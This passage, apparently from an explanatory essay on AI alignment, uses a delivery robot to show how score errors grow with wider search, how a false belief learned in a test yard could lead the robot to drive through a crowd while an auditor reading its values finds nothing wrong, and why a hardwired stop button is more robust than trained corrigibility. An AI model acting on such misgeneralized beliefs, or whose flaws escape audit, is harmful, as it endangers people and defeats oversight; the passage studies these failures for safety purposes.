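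A slight difference between a factor's score and its true value matters more as the agent considers more options. Suppose every available route has a true safety of 0.6, and each score is off by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. A robot that picks the safest-looking of three routes will choose one that scores 0.70 on average. If it can pick from 100 routes, the average rises to 0.80. The routes are no safer, but a wider search is more likely to find one whose score is much too high. When the errors are random, the extra search is only wasted. If the scores are instead too high in places where the robot fails to notice cyclists, a wider search will steer it towards those places.

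A wrong belief can do more damage than a slightly wrong concept. Suppose the company trains the network partly in a test yard where all the pedestrians are dummies, and the network learns that nobody can get hurt there. If it later mistakes a real square for the yard, it may give driving through a crowd the highest safety score. The weight on safety would still be 8, so an auditor who read the robot's values would find nothing wrong.

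Some people who accept the objection hope to give an agent a value that still works when its concepts are slightly wrong, such as a willingness to let people correct it. But the agent would still need a concept of correction, which could also be slightly wrong. The delivery company can handle one important case, stopping the agent, more simply by wiring a stop button directly to the motors. The button works whatever the network computes about the square, because it bypasses both the scores and the sum.
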